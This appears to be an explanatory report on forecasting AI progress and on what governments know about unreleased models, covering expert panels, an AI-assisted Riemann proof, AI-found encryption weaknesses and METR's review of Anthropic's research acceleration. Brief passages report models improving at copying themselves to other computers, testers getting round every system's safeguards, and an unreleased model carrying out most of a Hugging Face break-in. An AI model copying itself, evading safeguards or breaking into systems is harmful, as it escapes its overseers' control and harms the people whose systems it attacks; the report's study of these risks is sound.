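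People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. This matters for governments that try to choose advisers by their record. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but differ by decades on when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

The State of AI Report, an industry review, makes yearly predictions that provide a rougher comparison. By the report's own grading in *Predictions*, 33 of 69 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. A 48% hit rate would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for safe ones, and there are no probabilities to show which these were.

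### The expert panel and its timelines

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind and whether they were right to.

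The panel underestimated AI again in the spring of 2026. Its members forecast the length of the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

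Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much harder to check. The same survey defined AGI as a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 between a study published in 2018 and one from 2023. Researchers may have been responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

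Even careful pollsters can misreport what forecasters meant. The institute first announced that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any software engineer and find cures for cancer. Readers noticed that the panel had instead estimated what share of its members would later say that this scenario best matched reality. An expert could be almost certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the scenario and still think it very unlikely to be the best match. The institute corrected the report, but an official who had seen only the first version would have planned around a probability the experts had not given.

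### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Two independent groups confirmed the proof by computer the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

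A year earlier, Metaculus users had expected the proof in December 2059. The figures appear alongside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which users gave a 38% chance of resolving yes. They expected the next of the seven problems to be solved in September 2031, but OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

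Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that the forecast date for a solution was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, as Mowshowitz points out, so the most attentive ones probably expected a solution sooner, but nothing suggests that they expected it that month. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050".

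LEAP's experts appear to have done better. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which gets a Brier score of 0.16 if the Riemann proof counts. However, that score is respectable only because the deadline was so distant. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

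Whether a proof counts depends on the question. For LEAP, five specialists judge whether AI's help was substantial. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires the system to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work, so the Riemann proof may not qualify. Only 17 people had answered that question by mid-2026, and their median forecast was December 2035.

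A few people were right. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz made an even-money bet that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. A social media user predicted the date, 21 November 2026, four months in advance, but as part of a joke timeline. With so many people making predictions, a few were bound to be right by luck, and a government could not have known in advance which ones to believe.

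Within a week of the event, the market-implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but had no strong opinion on the new one. Market prices can therefore adjust to news within days without having been much use as a warning.

AI forecasters might do better than people, but they missed this event too. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that, in more general tests, several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because human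 forecasters in 2026 could also use better tools.

### Why good political forecasters missed AI progress

In politics, most leaders stay in office through a given year and most disputes do not become wars, so forecasters usually do well by starting from how often such events have happened. The same method can fail badly in AI. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years after the prizes were announced, which suggests a rate of about 4% a year for the whole list. That rate was a sensible starting point in 2025, but it did not account for AI as a new way to solve such problems, one that was improving every few months.

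The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated by a factor of 32 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year. The experts were even more optimistic about both. Telling forecasters to expect faster technological progress in general would therefore have made these forecasts worse.

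Another explanation, which has some merit, is that a few fast-moving questions make the record look worse than it is. Newspapers report the surprises, but few people remember the accurate forecasts. For example, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, and they were right. The tournament's results on AI also rest on just four closely related questions, and better language models raised the scores on all of them.

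The superforecasters' own numbers show how much this matters. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been

$$0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023\approx0.00003$$

or about one in 32,000. If a single cause drove them all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the figure for the least likely of the four, or about one in 43. Four related misses are therefore far weaker evidence of bad judgement than four separate ones. But a one-in-43 surprise is still a large one, and later forecasts by other groups, on hacking, weapons, revenue and the length of software tasks, mostly erred in the same direction.

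The forecasts for 2025 also suggest that AI progress is at least partly predictable. People who knew the latest scores forecast most benchmarks fairly accurately a year ahead. Their worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, where Epoch AI thinks some participants failed to extend the existing trend and others wrongly expected companies to withhold high scores. Participants had less data on AI's effects in the world and predicted those less accurately. They had no series of scores to extend when forecasting a proof of a famous conjecture.

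*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) found a similar pattern in politics, where accuracy fell fastest with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in the short run. An agency could run the same check on its AI analysts by asking them to forecast chip output, test scores and cyber attacks a year ahead, then comparing their forecasts with those of outsiders and with a simple trend. If the analysts cannot beat the trend on a subject over one year, their five-year forecasts about it deserve little weight.

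## What governments know about unreleased AI models

Anyone forecasting AI from past test scores needs the latest scores, and only the companies have those for the most capable models. The leading American companies are all working with unreleased models. Intelligence agencies set up to study foreign countries therefore lack information about laboratories at home. The government learns about unreleased models when a company tells officials about them, lets officials run tests or invites an outside evaluator, and in each case the company largely decides how much officials see.

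### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the American government, urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. In a joint statement with two other offices, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three offices did not consider this "an immediate and widespread threat". In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove many encryption methods but did not describe any of them as broken, as Sen reported in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*.

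Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the companies involved. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods. The only date they gave was "in recent months", so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

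The government knew about the companies' cryptography research before 2 December. The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave such research to small teams that coordinate closely with it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The New York Times reported a broader request to suspend the research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies seem to be continuing. They argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

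Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". The Record reported that the Americans had briefed the British, so his confirmation was a second opinion on the same finding.

Britain's NCSC kept its timetable in a statement on 3 December, advising organisations to complete the most urgent changes by 1 January 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their own in the first half of 2027. The companies probably have less old equipment to replace, so the gap doesn't prove that they and the NCSC disagree about the danger. Neither the NCSC nor the NSA has published the odds of an attack by any date. Those odds would help other organisations choose between the two timetables.

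### How serious the weaknesses might be

The best clues suggest that the research affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures most web connections and cryptocurrency wallets. An unnamed source told NBC News that it affected two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but not RSA, the other main method, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's guidance, which accepts RSA with large keys as a temporary measure. Officials have not confirmed this. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both methods were affected.

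Even if the source is right, the word "weaknesses" could mean very different things. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer picks a secret whole number $k$, multiplies a publicly known point $P$ on a curve by it, and publishes the result, $Q = kP$. Calculating $Q$ from $k$ is quick, but recovering $k$ from $Q$ on a 256-bit curve takes an ordinary computer about $2^{128}$ steps with the best published method. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

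A new method that needed only $2^{100}$ steps would be a remarkable mathematical result, but the same machine would still take 40,000 years to run it. A method that needed $2^{80}$ steps would take two weeks. The public could know that a discovery is valid without knowing which of these cases it is closer to.

Even officials who know the details may find them hard to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about earlier findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can check it by running the code. If a method only speeds up an attack that remains too slow to carry out, reviewers may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

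There is good reason to keep the method secret. Foreign agencies are already storing stolen encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and publishing the method could let them do so.

### Official warnings before December

No public official assessment from before December seems to have predicted that AI would find such weaknesses. Officials usually worried about quantum computers, which could break today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gave that as the reason for a June executive order on replacing encryption, and the NSA gave the same reason in its *News & Highlights* on 1 October. The March threat assessment also linked the danger to encryption with quantum computing. Britain's cyber forecasts focused on AI finding flaws in software.

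The AI company Anthropic gave a clearer public warning in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, but they gave forecasters good reason to raise their odds of a more serious result.

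The NSA's October notice may mean that its analysts had not raised their own estimates, or that they already knew about the new discoveries and could not mention them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the companies are withholding the dates.

Officials had nevertheless recommended the right remedy, a set of new standards designed to resist quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Organisations that had followed the advice early were therefore better protected in December, though partly by luck. The new standards aren't beyond doubt either, because that same week Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of them. The attack would take a quantum computer more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

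### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

A company can report a weakness in encryption as a definite finding, but how fast its research is accelerating is a matter of judgement, and the company has a stake in the answer.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The doubling mattered because Anthropic had promised that by then it would have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its own AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how the company then let METR, the independent evaluator, study its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks.

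METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. After comparing the August report with a private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

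This does not prove that Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" was false. If AI provided 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone made the research about

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

times as fast, which is just below the line. The two organisations also used different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period in which staff already had some help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks that the company has crossed its threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met it, but on the basis of what it expected from future models.

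METR needed the unreleased models to see the speed-up in AI progress clearly. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That trend includes three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone using only public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

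Some of the other evidence is weak. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from interviews and informal polls. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Readers are in much the same position when an intelligence agency publishes only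 the key judgements of an estimate.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is itself dangerous, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a government agency that could keep it confidential.

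### Relying on company reports

Intelligence agencies are normally cautious about reports from sources with a stake in how readers react. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR made its assessment. A company in that position may want investors to think its research is fast and regulators to think it is under control. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a reviewer who might contradict it and letting the criticism appear, but other companies don't have to do the same.

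Delay is another problem. Almost three months passed between the August report and METR's correction, and in roughly that time Anthropic finished training two more models. An official relying on the August report in October would have used an estimate that was too low when the company published it and had since gone out of date.

Agencies could reduce both problems by asking for data instead of conclusions. Every month or so, each company could give them the test scores, training dates and computing power of every large internal model, all in the same format. Analysts could then forecast the next scores and check how accurate their forecasts were. Analysts and companies would also have to agree on what "twice as fast" means, since two honest answers can easily differ, as in the arithmetic above.

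### Testing before release

Since 2024, government testers in Britain and the United States have had access to some models before release. That year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for skill in hacking, biology and software development. They can also test whether a model's safeguards work.

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of its results. In a December 2025 report, described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute said that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Models' success rate on tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though the institute thought they would probably fail in real conditions. It also found ways around the safeguards of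 every system it tested.

Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how much a company is using it or how quickly its successor will arrive. METR had to look at internal records to find that out.

An executive order in June 2026 gave the NSA a central role in the American system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the order calls for classified tests of models' hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide which models are advanced enough to qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids a compulsory licensing system. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one.

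Thirty days before release may be too late. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that models can be dangerous before the public gets them, and the events of 2026 support this. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was not yet available to outsiders, and unreleased models also made the encryption discoveries. A company could use a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

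The programme also leaves out open-weight models. Testing these early would arguably be more useful than testing the others, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release if officials find a problem.

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Clayton's position could allow the force to combine secret reports on foreign laboratories with what American companies disclose, and to compare the two. National Intelligence Estimates usually avoid such comparisons. The force would need information about unreleased models to assess the most advanced American systems, but the June order lets companies decide whether to offer those models for testing.

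### The case for more access and the objections

AI companies have made part of the case for access. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that the government needed to be able to quickly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic. Google was warier and urged the government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements". McCandlish argues that reviewers get a clearer picture when they can see more, and METR's findings are good evidence for this.

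Security is probably the strongest objection to sharing unreleased models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the worry that thieves could steal code-breaking discoveries from the laboratories. Every agency or evaluator that receives a copy of a model becomes another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Reviewers can lower this risk by working on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions, but then nobody else can check the evidence.

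Access is also expensive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for all its work, and its study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered only a few questions. A government that wanted current estimates for every leading developer would need several such teams working continuously, and it would compete with the companies for qualified staff.

Companies may also not trust officials with the information. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. It is already using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls, so their relations can affect what officials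 can test.

Government access does not guarantee that the public will learn anything. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise run with NIST. NIST never published the resulting report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

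Agreements with American companies would still give officials no direct information about unreleased Chinese models. Public tests put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones, but both sides may have stronger models they haven't released. With access to the unreleased American models, analysts could measure those directly, but to assess the Chinese ones they would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and whatever Chinese companies choose to release.
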